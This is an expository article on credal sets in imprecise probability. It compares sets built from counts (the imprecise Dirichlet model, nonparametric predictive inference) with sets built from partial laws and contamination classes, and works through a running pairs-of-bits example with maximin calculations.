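# Credal sets built from data and credal sets built from partial laws

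## What a credal set is and what its members can mean

A credal set is a set of probability distributions used in place of a single distribution when the available information does not determine one. The philosopher Isaac Levi named these sets in the 1970s, and the statistician Peter Walley published a general theory of them in 1991 under the name imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) lists statistics, engineering, economics and physics among the fields that use the idea.

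People build credal sets either from observations or from regularities. The imprecise Dirichlet model, for example, turns counts of observations into probability intervals. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, starts from regularities. Its hypotheses are partial laws, each of which fixes some features of the world and leaves the rest arbitrary. The credal set of a law contains every distribution that obeys it. Both methods can produce the same interval of probabilities, but what an agent should then expect, learn and do may still differ, because the members of the two sets may mean different things.

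### Distributions, bounds and the worst case

A probability distribution over a list of outcomes gives each outcome a number that is zero or more, and the numbers add up to 1. With two outcomes, one number is enough, since the other follows from it.

The standard illustration comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) describes a version with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. People will usually give the same amount for a bet that pays $100 on red as for one that pays $100 on black from the same urn, but they give less for either bet when the mix is unknown. No single distribution accounts for this, because if red has probability p, the two bets are worth 100p and 100(1 − p) dollars, which add up to $100 for any urn.

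Suppose someone learns that the unknown urn holds at most 25 red balls. The probability of red is then somewhere from 0 to 0.25, and the credal set is that interval. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that every nonempty closed convex set of distributions on two outcomes corresponds to an interval. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the credal set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Red has lower probability 0 and upper probability 0.25, while black has lower probability 0.75 and upper probability 1. The upper probability of an event is always 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite.

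A credal set is the whole collection of distributions, and with three or more outcomes the intervals that summarize it no longer capture all its information. Another of Ellsberg's urns, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but they add up to exactly 2/3 in every member of the set, which one can't infer from those two intervals alone.

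Bets and other options need an expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. For an option with payoff f and a credal set K, the worst-case expectation is

  min over P in K of E_P[f],

the lowest expected payoff that any member yields. For an interval on one yes-or-no outcome the minimum always sits at an endpoint, as De Cooman and De Bock (2021), in *Randomness is inherently imprecise*, spell out: at the lower end if the payoff is larger when the outcome happens, at the upper end if it is smaller. So with at most 25 red balls, a $100 bet on red has a worst-case expectation of $0 and a $100 bet on black one of $75.

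Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst-case expectation is highest. A maximin agent offered one of the two bets for free takes black. It would pay up to $75 for black and nothing for red, a total $25 short of the $100 prize because the agent doesn't know the mix. The rule also reproduces the behaviour that Ellsberg described. Kosoy calculates that if the interval for red runs from 1/2 − t to 1/2 + t, both bets are worth 100(1/2 − t) dollars, which is less than the $50 that a bet on the known urn is worth.

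Under maximin, randomising can beat every fixed choice, which it never does under a single distribution. If nothing is known about the mix, a bet on either colour has a worst-case expected payoff of $0. Provided the urn's contents do not depend on the toss, an agent that chooses its colour by tossing a fair coin wins with probability one half whatever the mix, so its worst-case expected payoff is $50.

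### Why the set is closed and convex

From here on, a credal set is a nonempty closed convex set of distributions, as defined in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026). *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that many authors assume convexity, and often closedness, although a set of plausible distributions need not have either property.

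A credal set is closed if it contains its own limits. If a set contains every probability of red above 0 and up to 0.25, the expected payoff of a bet on red can be arbitrarily close to $0, but no member gives exactly $0, so the set has no worst member for this bet. Adding 0 makes the set closed and gives it a worst member.

A set is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, so if P and Q belong, θP + (1 − θ)Q also belongs for any weight θ between 0 and 1. Taken literally, the urn's set is not convex, because balls come in whole numbers and the probability of red can take only the 26 values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.25. But an agent that allows for an urn with no red balls and an urn with 25 has little reason to exclude a coin toss that chooses between them. The toss gives red a probability of 0.125, which no whole number of red balls out of 100 can produce. Levi's own argument,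 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, was that someone torn between two distributions should not rule out their weighted averages, since these are potential resolutions of the conflict. The encyclopedia describes his case for singling out averages as not very clearly spelled out.

For maximin, there is a simpler reason to use the closed convex hull, and it does not depend on any view of conflict. The hull is the smallest closed convex set that contains the original set. Expected value is linear, so a mixture of P and Q has the expected payoff θE_P[f] + (1 − θ)E_Q[f], which lies between E_P[f] and E_Q[f]. Adding limits does not lower the worst case either, at least for payoffs that vary continuously with the outcome, because the expected payoff under a limit is the limit of the members' expected payoffs. Replacing the original set with its hull therefore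 changes neither the worst-case expectation of any option nor the maximin choice. Kosoy concludes that one may as well consider only closed convex sets.

The equivalence holds for maximin, but taking the convex hull can lose other properties, such as independence. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 1/3 and another with probability 2/3, and successive tosses of either coin are independent. In an equal mixture of the two, the chance of heads on each toss is 1/2, so two heads would have probability 1/4 if the tosses were independent. Its actual probability is 5/18, so the tosses are not independent under the mixture. Anyone who wants a set of independent processes, and not merely the right worst-case values, has to keep track of which members the hull has added.

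### Assumptions about repeated observations

Observations are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., when each comes from the same distribution and none affects another. Draws from a single sealed urn are i.i.d. if each ball goes back before the next draw. If p is the probability of drawing red, a particular sequence of n draws with k red balls has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n − k), so only the counts matter for estimating p. In a similar marble-drawing example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the i.i.d. assumption among the things the agent takes for granted before any uncertainty enters the model. A credal set for p can express doubt about the value of p, but usually not about whether there is a single p.

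Exchangeability is weaker, requiring only that the joint probability of the observations not depend on their order. If someone picks one of the two coins above at random and tosses it twice, heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads both have probability 2/9, so the tosses are exchangeable. They are not independent, because a head on the first toss is evidence about which coin was picked and raises the probability of a second head from 1/2 to 5/9. Counts of past observations change the probability of the next one in the same way.

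Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of the learner's fully specified hypotheses. A learner relies on it whether it considers only i.i.d. draws or a far richer list of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the assumption is often unrealistic for agents in the physical world, since an exact description of the world would need an astronomically large number of states. Kosoy and Pathak add a difficulty that more computing power would not remove. When two players learn about each other, the strategy that does well against every strategy on a player's list may not itself be on the list, in which case at least one player faces an opponent outside its hypotheses.

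### Candidates for one truth, or behaviours that nature may use

The definition of a credal set does not specify what a member represents. For example, the earlier interval from 0 to 0.25 for red could fit two different urns equally well.

On the candidate reading, one member of the credal set is correct and the others are wrong. The first urn, for example, was filled and sealed long ago, so it has one true proportion of red balls. *Inference with Seperately Specified Sets of Probabilities in Credal Networks* (2013) calls this the "sensitivity analysis" interpretation, in which the set contains a "correct" model. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) describes each member as "a complete measure" that can be used in an ordinary decision model, although the evidence does not justify selecting one as uniquely correct. The width of the set reflects a shortage of evidence,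 so *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) treats it as epistemic uncertainty, which more data should reduce, as opposed to the irreducible chance in the outcomes.

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) follows this reading closely. It assumes i.i.d. training data and a single ground-truth distribution for each case. Its method keeps the distributions that explain the nearby data almost as well as the best-fitting one does, and the distance it allows from the best fit is inversely proportional to the amount of evidence. The method then guards against the worst remaining distribution, so one can use maximin without thinking of nature as an opponent.

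The second urn has a keeper who restocks it before every draw and follows one rule, which is never to have more than 25 red balls in it. There is therefore no fixed proportion to discover. The members of the set are the behaviours that the rule permits, and the keeper, who plays the role of nature, may use any of them at any time. This can be called the menu reading, because Appel and Kosoy describe the set as "a menu of choices" open to an adversarial environment. They require only that, after every history and for every action of the agent, the distribution of the next observation belong to the set that the law assigns to that action. Nature may choose differently each round and may respond to the agent's past actions. One of their examples is a household robot. Fixed distributions describe the robot's movements and the objects around it fairly well, but describing people requires a set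 of distributions, and how people behave may depend on how the robot treated them earlier.

For the sealed urn, a thousand black draws in a row are strong evidence that red balls are very rare or absent. For the restocked urn, the same record is evidence only of what the keeper has done so far, and the next draw may still have a 0.25 probability of being red. One can still try to learn which rule the keeper follows, but this differs from searching for the one true proportion because several rules can hold at once. For example, an urn that never has more than 25 red balls also never has more than 40.

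A single model can combine the readings. In Kosoy's example, a city sets its traffic lights each day. The expected total number of leisure trips to the beach and the cinema is an unknown constant, which the learner can estimate with increasing accuracy. The split between the two destinations varies with the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves, and the model does not constrain it.

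The menu reading can still involve ignorance of a single distribution, because the keeper must follow some process, and a full description of that process would be one distribution over the entire sequence of draws. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) assumes that one true probability measure generates the observations. It may be any measure in the set, and its distribution can change from step to step and even depend on the forecasts made about it. The menu reading therefore doesn't assume a constant proportion behind the draws, so we can't use frequencies to infer one. A wide interval also doesn't always mean that the process has been studied incompletely. De Cooman and De Bock prove that some sequences of zeros and ones are random for a constant interval forecast but not for any more precise computable forecast, even one that varies from step to step.

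A credal set meant to express doubt about fixed probabilities can easily end up allowing those probabilities to change over time, without the analyst noticing. *Sensitivity analysis for finite Markov chains in discrete time* (2014) starts with an analyst who is unsure of the probabilities in a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one, and who replaces them with credal sets. Some of the processes compatible with those sets are not Markov chains.

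### Ten pairs of bits

Suppose bits arrive in pairs. The copy rule requires the second bit of each pair to repeat the first, but does not constrain the first. Kosoy used such a sequence to illustrate that a forecaster should learn to give the repetition high probability, however the first bits behave. In Kusum's treatment, the rule specifies a family of compatible laws without assigning them prior probabilities. The permitted probability that the next bit is 1 ranges from 0 to 1 at the start of a pair, and narrows to a single value once the first bit is known.

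Ten pairs have come in under this rule:

| Pair | 11 | 00 | 01 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times observed | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

If the pairs are exchangeable, their order carries no further information, so a statistician who has never heard of the copy rule has only the counts for the four categories, 6, 4, 0 and 0, to work with. For an agent that holds the copy rule as a law, the split of six to four does not alter what the rule permits next. The rule permits a steady 60 per cent of ones among the first bits, but also strict alternation, or first bits chosen to make the forecaster's predictions fail. The evidence for the rule is the two zeros, since it could have failed on any of the ten pairs and did not.

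A set built from these counts differs from a set built on the law in five respects. The first is what must be assumed about how the pairs arose, and whether that assumption sits inside the set or outside it. The second is whether an eleventh and a twelfth pair must follow the same distribution. The third is whether a thousand more pairs would narrow the set or only make the agent surer which law holds. The fourth is which bets maximin recommends on the first bit of a pair, and on the second bit once the first is known. The fifth is what data, perhaps a single 01, would show that the set was wrong.

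## Building the set from counts: the imprecise Dirichlet model

The imprecise Dirichlet model (IDM) turns counts into a credal set. Walley (1996) designed it for observations that fall into categories, when there is no prior information about how common each category is. His standard problem is a bag of coloured marbles with unknown contents. Someone draws a few marbles, and the task is to give a probability that the next one will be red.

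### From counts to an interval

Suppose there are K categories and category j has a fixed but unknown chance θ_j, with the chances adding up to 1. If the observations are i.i.d., a particular sequence in which category j occurs n_j times has probability

  θ_1^(n_1) × θ_2^(n_2) × … × θ_K^(n_K).

Statisticians call this expression the multinomial likelihood when they treat it as a function of the chances. With two categories it reduces to the formula p^k (1 − p)^(n − k) for a single urn.

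A Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of the chances and represents opinion before the data arrive. A common choice is a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

  θ_1^(s t_1 − 1) × θ_2^(s t_2 − 1) × … × θ_K^(s t_K − 1).

The numbers t_1 to t_K are positive and add up to 1, and t_j is the probability that the first observation falls into category j. The strength s is also positive, and a larger s concentrates the prior more closely around t.

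Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. Both are products of powers of the same chances, so the exponents add, and the result is another Dirichlet distribution with n_j + s t_j in place of s t_j. If N is the total number of observations, the probability that the next one falls into category j is then

  (n_j + s t_j) / (N + s).

This is a weighted average of the observed frequency n_j/N, with weight N, and the prior probability t_j, with weight s. The prior therefore counts as much as s observations.

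So far this is ordinary Bayesian statistics. Walley's addition was to fix s and use every possible t at once. Bayes' rule updates each of these priors separately, and the results range between

  lower probability = n_j / (N + s) and upper probability = (n_j + s) / (N + s).

The predictions approach the lower bound as t_j approaches 0 and the upper bound as t_j approaches 1. With these limits included, the credal set for the next observation contains every mixture that gives weight N/(N + s) to the observed frequencies and weight s/(N + s) to an arbitrary distribution.

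With no data, the interval runs from 0 to 1, which statisticians call a vacuous prediction. Its width is s/(N + s), so it falls to one half after s observations. Martin (2022) notes in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics* that both bounds converge to the true probability as i.i.d. data accumulate.

In Walley's example, six draws from a bag of marbles give blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With s = 2, the probability that the next marble is red lies between 1/8 and 3/8, and with s = 1 it lies between 1/7 and 2/7. The updated priors also bound the probability that at least half the marbles in the bag are red. Lee recomputed Walley's results as worked examples for a software package and finds that this probability lies between 0.008 and 0.227 with s = 2.

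### The ten pairs in two codings

The ten pairs of the running example contain twenty bits, and twelve of them are ones. If each bit is one observation, there are two categories and N = 20. With s = 2, the probability that the next bit is a 1 lies between 12/22 and 14/22, or about 0.55 to 0.64.

This coding misses the copy rule, because any other arrangement of twelve ones and eight zeros would give the same counts. One can check how badly by predicting the first bit of a new pair, adding it to the counts and then predicting the second. Under a single prior, the probability that the two bits match is

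  [a(a + 1) + b(b + 1)] / (22 × 23),

where a = 12 + 2t, b = 8 + 2(1 − t), and t is the prior probability of a 1. Over all values of t, this runs from about 0.53 to 0.56. Two tosses of a fair coin match with probability 0.5, so ten perfect repetitions have had almost no effect.

If each pair is one observation, there are four categories and N = 10. With s = 2, the intervals are:

| Next pair | Times observed | Lower probability | Upper probability |
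|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6 | 6/12 | 8/12 |
| 00 | 4 | 4/12 | 6/12 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 2/12 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 2/12 |
| 11 or 00 | 10 | 10/12 | 1 |

The lower probability of copying is now 10/12, or about 0.83. The upper probability of a mismatch is 2/12 rather than 4/12, because 01 and 10 share the prior's weight of 2.

Once the first bit of the next pair is known, only the pairs that began with the same bit count as evidence. After a 1, the probability of another 1 is (6 + 2t_11)/(6 + 2t_11 + 2t_10), which has a lower bound of 6/8. After a 0, the lower probability of another 0 is 4/6. The copy rule covers both cases, but the IDM estimates "1 follows 1" and "0 follows 0" separately, each from its own counts.

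The IDM can estimate how often a pattern occurs only if the analyst has chosen categories in which the pattern is visible. Its formulas do not specify that the bits should be grouped in pairs, or where the first pair should start. Cutting the stream one bit late would combine the second bit of each pair with the first bit of the next, and the copy rule does not relate those two bits. Detecting a rule that linked each pair to the one before it would require blocks of four bits, which means sixteen categories and only five observations.

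### Ignorance and the grouping of outcomes

The main argument for the IDM is that a single prior can't express ignorance without depending on an arbitrary list of categories. After one red marble in six draws, a uniform prior, which treats all values of the chances alike, gives red a probability of 1/4 if the categories are "red" and "not red". Relabelling the colours tells the analyst nothing about the bag, but in Lee's recomputation of Walley's comparison it changes the probability to 1/5 with four categories, one of which is red, and to 1/3 with three categories, two of which count as red.

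With s = 2, the IDM gives an interval from 1/8 to 3/8 in all three cases. Merging categories adds their counts and leaves s unchanged, so the interval depends only on how often the event occurred and the total number of draws. Walley made this a general requirement, called the representation invariance principle, that inferences should not depend on how the analyst divides up the possible outcomes.

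Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009) set out two principles of initial ignorance in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*. The symmetry principle rules out favouring any category over another. The embedding principle requires an event's probability to stay the same when the categories around it are refined or merged. Walley proved that only the vacuous prediction, which gives every uncertain event a probability interval from 0 to 1, satisfies both. The IDM starts from that prediction but can still learn from data.

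Merging 11 and 00 into a single category called "match" leaves the lower probability at 10/12, as representation invariance requires. The principle does not cover going from pairs to single bits, because that changes what counts as one observation, so the two codings of the bits need not agree.

A further advantage is that the interval's width shows how much evidence there is. Bernard (2006) points out in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, a set of course slides, that a symmetric prior on two categories gives each a probability of 1/2 both before any data and after 100 observations of each. With s = 2, the IDM's interval shrinks from [0, 1] to [100/202, 102/202].

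These arguments do not single out the IDM, however. In *Coherent Predictive Inference under Exchangeability with Imprecise Probabilities*, De Cooman, De Bock and Diniz show that infinitely many models satisfy both a strong form of representation invariance and specificity, a principle that lets the analyst answer questions about some of the categories with a model of just those categories. This disproves the conjecture that the IDM is the only such model. Among these models, the IDM makes the most cautious predictions for the next observation only under an additional technical condition.

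### The dispute over s

The principles also don't determine s. As s approaches 0, the interval shrinks to the observed frequency, so after a single red marble, the probability that the next one is red approaches 1. With a very large s, the data hardly affect the interval. Walley suggested 1 or 2. For the ten pairs, using s = 1 instead of s = 2 raises the lower probability of copying from 10/12 to 10/11.

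Bernard's argument that s should be at least 1 comes from classical significance tests. Suppose a trial has eight successes and two failures, and the hypothesis is that the chance of success is at most 1/2. The p-value is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if the chance is exactly 1/2. It depends on when the experimenter planned to stop and on whether the observed result itself counts as extreme. Across the usual conventions, it ranges from 11/1024 to 56/1024. With s = 1, these two numbers are the IDM's lower and upper probabilities for the hypothesis, so the interval contains the p-value under each of these conventions.

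His argument for 2 concerns the average of a quantity with many possible values. The set includes a prior that treats all values of the average as equally likely only if s is at least 2. Bernard considered the question unsettled and listed finding a principle that limits s from above as an open problem.

In *Learning from multinomial data*, Coolen and Augustin (2005) repeat an objection to small values of s. After a single draw from a bag of marbles with unknown contents, the lower probability that the next marble has the same colour is 1/(1 + s). That is 1/2 for s = 1 and 1/3 for s = 2, which seems high for an analyst who does not know how many colours there are. A larger s would reduce this lower probability, but would also widen every other interval.

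As data accumulate, the dispute mostly disappears for common events, but it can persist for rare ones. In one of Bernard's examples, a category has not occurred in 100 observations, and we want to know whether its chance is above or below one in a thousand. With s = 1, the lower and upper probabilities of either answer still differ by 0.905. A hundred pairs without a mismatch would leave the same doubt about whether the copy rule fails more than once in a thousand pairs.

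### Why the set leaves out the strongest priors

Walley showed that completely vacuous prior beliefs remain vacuous whatever the data are, so we can't learn from the counts if we include every prior instead of fixing s.

To see why, take a Dirichlet prior with s = 1,000 and almost all its weight on the pair 01. After ten pairs, none of them 01, it still gives 01 a probability of about 1,000/1,010, or 0.99. A million such pairs would overwhelm this prior, but a prior with s = 100 million would still give about 0.99. However much data there is, a set with no limit on s contains a prior strong enough to keep the probability of 01 close to 1, so the upper probability of 01 stays at 1 and the lower probability of copying stays at 0.

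Fixing s removes these priors. Each remaining prior counts for s observations, so the data eventually outweigh all of them. But fixing s also means that the analyst does not start out completely ignorant. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of red and black marbles. Two draws with replacement then differ in colour half the time. Yet before any draws, every prior in the IDM with two categories and s = 2 gives this event a probability of at most 1/3. Piatti and colleagues therefore call the initial state near-ignorance, since it is vacuous about the next observation but not about everything that depends on the chances.

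De Cooman, Miranda and Quaeghebeur (2007) prove in *Representation insensitivity in immediate prediction under exchangeability* that an agent can treat the observations as exchangeable, ignore how the categories are grouped, and still never learn anything. They conclude that learning takes a "leap of faith" beyond these two requirements, and in the IDM that leap is the choice of a finite s.

### When an observation may be a mistake

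The IDM's ability to learn also depends on perfect observation. *Limits of Learning from Imperfect Observations under Prior Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and Trojani, 2005) is about observations whose true category is hidden and whose reading may be wrong. The analyst knows the probability of every reading given every true category, uses the IDM's priors for the true categories, and wants to predict the next true category.

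If every true category can produce every reading, the prediction remains vacuous for any number of readings and any error rate above zero. In one of the paper's examples, s = 2 and there are two readings, both showing category 1. With perfect observation, the probability that the next item belongs to category 1 is between 1/2 and 1. With any positive probability of a misreading, the interval is 0 to 1.

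The reason is again the extreme priors. Under a prior with t_1 near 0, almost everything is expected to belong to category 2, and the two readings can be explained as two mistakes. The probability of two mistakes, ε², may be tiny, but it is fixed, whereas t_1 can be as close to 0 as one likes. For a small enough t_1, two mistakes are far more probable than a true category 1, so the readings hardly change the prior.

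The exact conditions for learning with the IDM are as follows:

- The upper probability of a category falls below 1 if and only if at least one of the readings is one that this category can never produce.
- The lower probability of a category rises above 0 if and only if at least one of the readings is one that this category can produce and no other category can.

Piatti and colleagues later extended the negative result to every near-ignorance set of priors. If the likelihood of the readings is continuous and positive for all values of the chances, any expected value of a continuous function of the chances that was vacuous before the data remains vacuous afterwards. One of their examples is a medical test that can give both false positives and false negatives. However many people take it, the results don't narrow the bounds on the expected prevalence of the disease.

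For the copy rule, suppose each bit independently has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before anyone records it. Any true pair can produce any recorded pair, so the lower probability of copying falls from 10/12 to 0. If errors could only turn a 0 into a 1, a recorded 00 would have to be a true 00, and the four recorded 00s would keep the lower probability of copying at 4/12 or above.

The practical importance of this is less clear. In another of their examples, category 1 accounts for 12 of 35 readings and one reading in five is wrong. On a plot over the full range of t_1, the probability of category 1 appears to reach only about 0.34, because it climbs to 1 only where t_1 is above 0.99999. Preliminary experiments by Piatti and colleagues suggest that learning resumes once the set excludes priors very close to certainty. But the first prediction is then no longer vacuous, and they had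 no principled way to decide which priors to exclude.

Predicting the next reading instead of the next true category doesn't solve the problem. If the model accounts for the errors, the probability of each reading can still be anywhere in the range that the error rates allow. Applying the standard IDM to the readings and correcting for errors afterwards can give impossible answers. For example, if none of ten readings is category 1, the error rate is 0.2 and s = 2, even the corrected upper probability of category 1 is about −0.06.

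Most users assume there are no errors, and Piatti and colleagues acknowledge that this has given useful results in several applications. They call the conflict between theory and practice an open problem. The theorem counts more against the claim of starting from ignorance than against the intervals themselves, because imperfect readings can still narrow a set that rules out near-certainty at the start.

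### Predicting without a prior

Coolen and Augustin's nonparametric predictive inference needs neither priors nor a value for s. They model the next observation as the spin of an arrow on a wheel, where each category occupies a single segment of unknown size. The N past observations are lines that divide the wheel into N slices, and the arrow is equally likely to stop in any slice.

Lines for the same category lie next to each other. A slice between two of them must belong to that category, but a slice between lines for different categories may belong to either of them or to a category that has not yet appeared. Once at least two categories have appeared, the probability of a category that has occurred n_j times therefore lies between (n_j − 1)/N and (n_j + 1)/N. For the marbles, the probability of red lies between 0 and 2/6. A colour has a positive lower probability only after it has occurred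 twice, which avoids the high lower probability that the IDM gives after a single draw.

This method violates representation invariance. If 11 and 00 are separate categories, five slices lie between the lines for 11 and three between the lines for 00, so the lower probability of copying is 8/10. If the analyst records only "match" or "mismatch", nine slices lie between the lines for matches, so the lower probability is 9/10. Coolen and Augustin defend the difference by arguing that a more detailed description of the same data leaves less information about each category, so the intervals should be wider.

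They also object that the IDM does not take into account how varied the observations have been. With s = 2, its upper probability of a new colour after six draws is 2/8, whether all six marbles had the same colour or each had a different one. On the wheel, the upper probability is 1/6 in the first case and 1 in the second. This seems an advantage of the wheel when the list of categories is open, though it matters less for pairs of bits, which have only four possible values. The IDM can be used for a wider range of questions, including questions about the chances themselves, and can incorporate prior information more easily. The wheel also depends on an assumption, the single-segment rule, without which all its predictions would be vacuous.

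### What the user has assumed

An analyst who reports a lower probability of 10/12 for copying has decided that pairs are the units of observation, that nobody misread any of the bits and that s is 2. The width of the interval, 2/12, does not reflect any doubt about these decisions.

It does not include doubt about the sampling model either. Every prior in the set is an opinion about one fixed list of chances, so the IDM follows the candidate reading, and the pairs are exchangeable under all its members. Bernard describes a version he developed with Walley that does without the unknown chances and assumes only that past and future observations are exchangeable. Its predictions are identical. Both versions give the same intervals for six 11s followed by four 00s as for the same ten pairs in a mixed order, although the first sequence might be a sign that the source had changed.

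## Building the set around a best guess: contamination classes

A contamination class is a credal set that surrounds a single distribution. The analyst chooses a best guess p0 and a number ε between 0 and 1, and the set contains every mixture

  (1 − ε)p0 + εq,

where q can be any distribution at all. With finitely many outcomes, as *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (2013) notes, the set is the convex hull of the mixtures in which q puts all its probability on one outcome.

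An event A is least probable when q never produces it and most probable when q always does, so its probability ranges from (1 − ε)p0(A) to (1 − ε)p0(A) + ε, unless A is certain or impossible. If p0 assigns probability 0.6 to a 1 and ε = 0.1, the interval runs from 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to 0.54 + 0.1 = 0.64. The worst-case expectation of a payoff f is (1 − ε)E_p0[f] + ε min f, so a maximin agent values a $100 bet on a 1 at $54 and a $100 bet on a 0 at $36.

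The intervals for the separate outcomes fully determine a contamination class, unlike the intervals for the separate colours of Ellsberg's marbles, which left out some of the information in the set. A distribution belongs to the class exactly when it gives every outcome at least 1 − ε times the probability that p0 does, because the remainder after subtracting (1 − ε)p0 can serve as εq.

### A doubtful prior or a doubtful source

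The same formula can express doubt about an opinion or about the data. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, apply it to a prior. Their p0 is the prior the analyst elicited, and ε is how much error the analyst thinks it could contain. They still assume that every observation comes from the sampling model with one fixed parameter value, so the data are not in doubt.

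The statistician Peter Huber had applied the formula to the source of the data in 1964. In his model, a share 1 − ε of the observations comes from the distribution of interest and the rest comes from something else, such as a faulty instrument. (A partial law stating only that a sensor works with probability 1 − ε yields a set of the same shape.)

More data can correct a bad prior, but it can't remove the uncertainty caused by a contaminated source. Suppose that 60 per cent of a very long run of bits are ones. If the prior was the only thing in doubt, the chance of a 1 is almost certainly close to 0.6. If one bit in ten comes from an unknown source, the chance of a 1 in the clean source can be anything from 0.5/0.9 to 0.6/0.9, or about 0.56 to 0.67, and a longer run will not narrow that range.

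### The range of posterior probabilities

With a contaminated prior, the question is how far the posterior probability of an event A can vary. Let m be the average likelihood of the data under the base prior, and P0 the posterior probability of A under that prior. Let a be the part of the average likelihood under q that comes from parameter values in A, and b the part from values outside A. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability

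  [(1 − ε)m P0 + εa] / [(1 − ε)m + ε(a + b)].

Increasing a raises this fraction and increasing b lowers it. The maximum therefore occurs when q puts all its probability on the value in A that fits the data best, and the minimum when q puts it all on the best-fitting value outside A. Write r(A) for the highest likelihood in A divided by m, and k for ε/(1 − ε). Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by (1 − ε)m gives

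  upper probability = (P0 + k r(A)) / (1 + k r(A))

  lower probability = P0 / (1 + k r(not A)).

Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, prove these formulas and credit them to a 1973 paper by Huber.

For a small case, suppose there are only two hypotheses about the pairs of bits. Either the copy rule holds, or the second bit is an independent toss of a fair coin. Ten matching pairs have probability 1 under the copy rule and 1/1,024 under the coin hypothesis, leaving aside the first bits, which both hypotheses treat alike. With ε = 0.1, the probability of the copy rule is:

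| Base prior probability | Range before the data | Range after ten matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.9988 to 0.9992 |
| 0.001 | 0.0009 to 0.1009 | 0.48 to 0.99 |

In the first row, the contamination hardly matters. In the second, the data contradict the base prior, and the range becomes five times as wide as before. Statisticians call such widening dilation, as *On the Local Lipschitz Stability of Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2019) explains. The dilation does not last in this example, since after twenty matches even the lower probability is about 0.999.

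Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, describes this sensitivity to conflict as typical of sets built around a best guess. Near-ignorance sets have no best guess for the data to conflict with. For example, the width of the IDM's interval is s/(N + s) whatever the counts.

Many analysts restrict q, because an arbitrary q includes priors that hardly anyone would hold. Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, allows only contaminations that leave the prior with a single peak in its original place. In one example, the base prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, there is one observation with variance 1, and ε = 0.1. When the observation is 1, the posterior probability of the base prior's 95 per cent region ranges from 0.945 to 0.951. When it is 3, further from the prior mean, the range is 0.861 to 0.963. With arbitrary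 contaminations, Huber's formulas give much wider ranges: 0.86 to 0.96 for an observation of 1, and 0.55 to 0.97 for an observation of 3.

Arbitrary contaminations can even make a credible region's lower probability fall as data accumulate. If 10,000 such observations averaged 1, the 95 per cent region would be very narrow, but its lower probability would be only about 0.24, because q can put all its probability on a single value just outside the region. That value fits the data far better than the base prior does on average, since the base prior spreads its probability over many values that the data have ruled out. Al-Labadi and Evans identify the regions whose posterior probability varies least under contamination, but show that even the probabilities of these regions can vary by nearly 1.

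### The IDM as a contamination class

The IDM's credal set for the next observation is also a contamination class, since it mixes the observed frequencies, p0, with an arbitrary distribution given weight ε = s/(N + s). For the ten pairs with s = 2, ε is 2/12, or 1/6. The probability of the pair 11 then runs from 5/6 × 0.6 = 6/12 to 6/12 + 1/6 = 8/12, as it did under the IDM. Coolen and Augustin credit this reading to Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, who commented on Walley's 1996 paper.

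The two methods differ in what happens to ε as N grows. In the IDM it shrinks, whereas an analyst who contaminates a best guess usually holds it fixed. A fixed ε around the observed frequencies is equivalent to an IDM with s = Nε/(1 − ε):

| Pairs observed | ε in the IDM with s = 2 | s equivalent to a fixed ε of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.167 | 1.1 |
| 18 | 0.100 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 111 |

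So holding ε fixed amounts to using a prior that gets stronger in proportion to the data, and the data can never outweigh it. After a million matching pairs, the lower probability of copying would still be 0.9, compared with more than 0.99999 under the IDM.

*An Imprecise SHAP as a Tool for Explaining the Class Probability Distributions* (2021) notes that one can also set ε from the sample size, which makes the two methods equivalent to some extent. This makes sense if ε represents a shortage of data, which eases as observations arrive, but less so if it represents a sensor that fails one time in ten, since the sensor may go on failing at that rate. *Towards Privacy-Aware Bayesian Networks* (2025) keeps the methods separate and describes contamination as a way to add uncertainty to a network that already has its probabilities.

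### Where ε comes from

When the best guess is a prior, ε is a judgement about how wrong the elicited prior may be. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) quotes the statistician James Berger's view that nobody can elicit a prior without error, especially in a finite amount of time. But someone who can't state a prior exactly may not be able to state ε exactly either.

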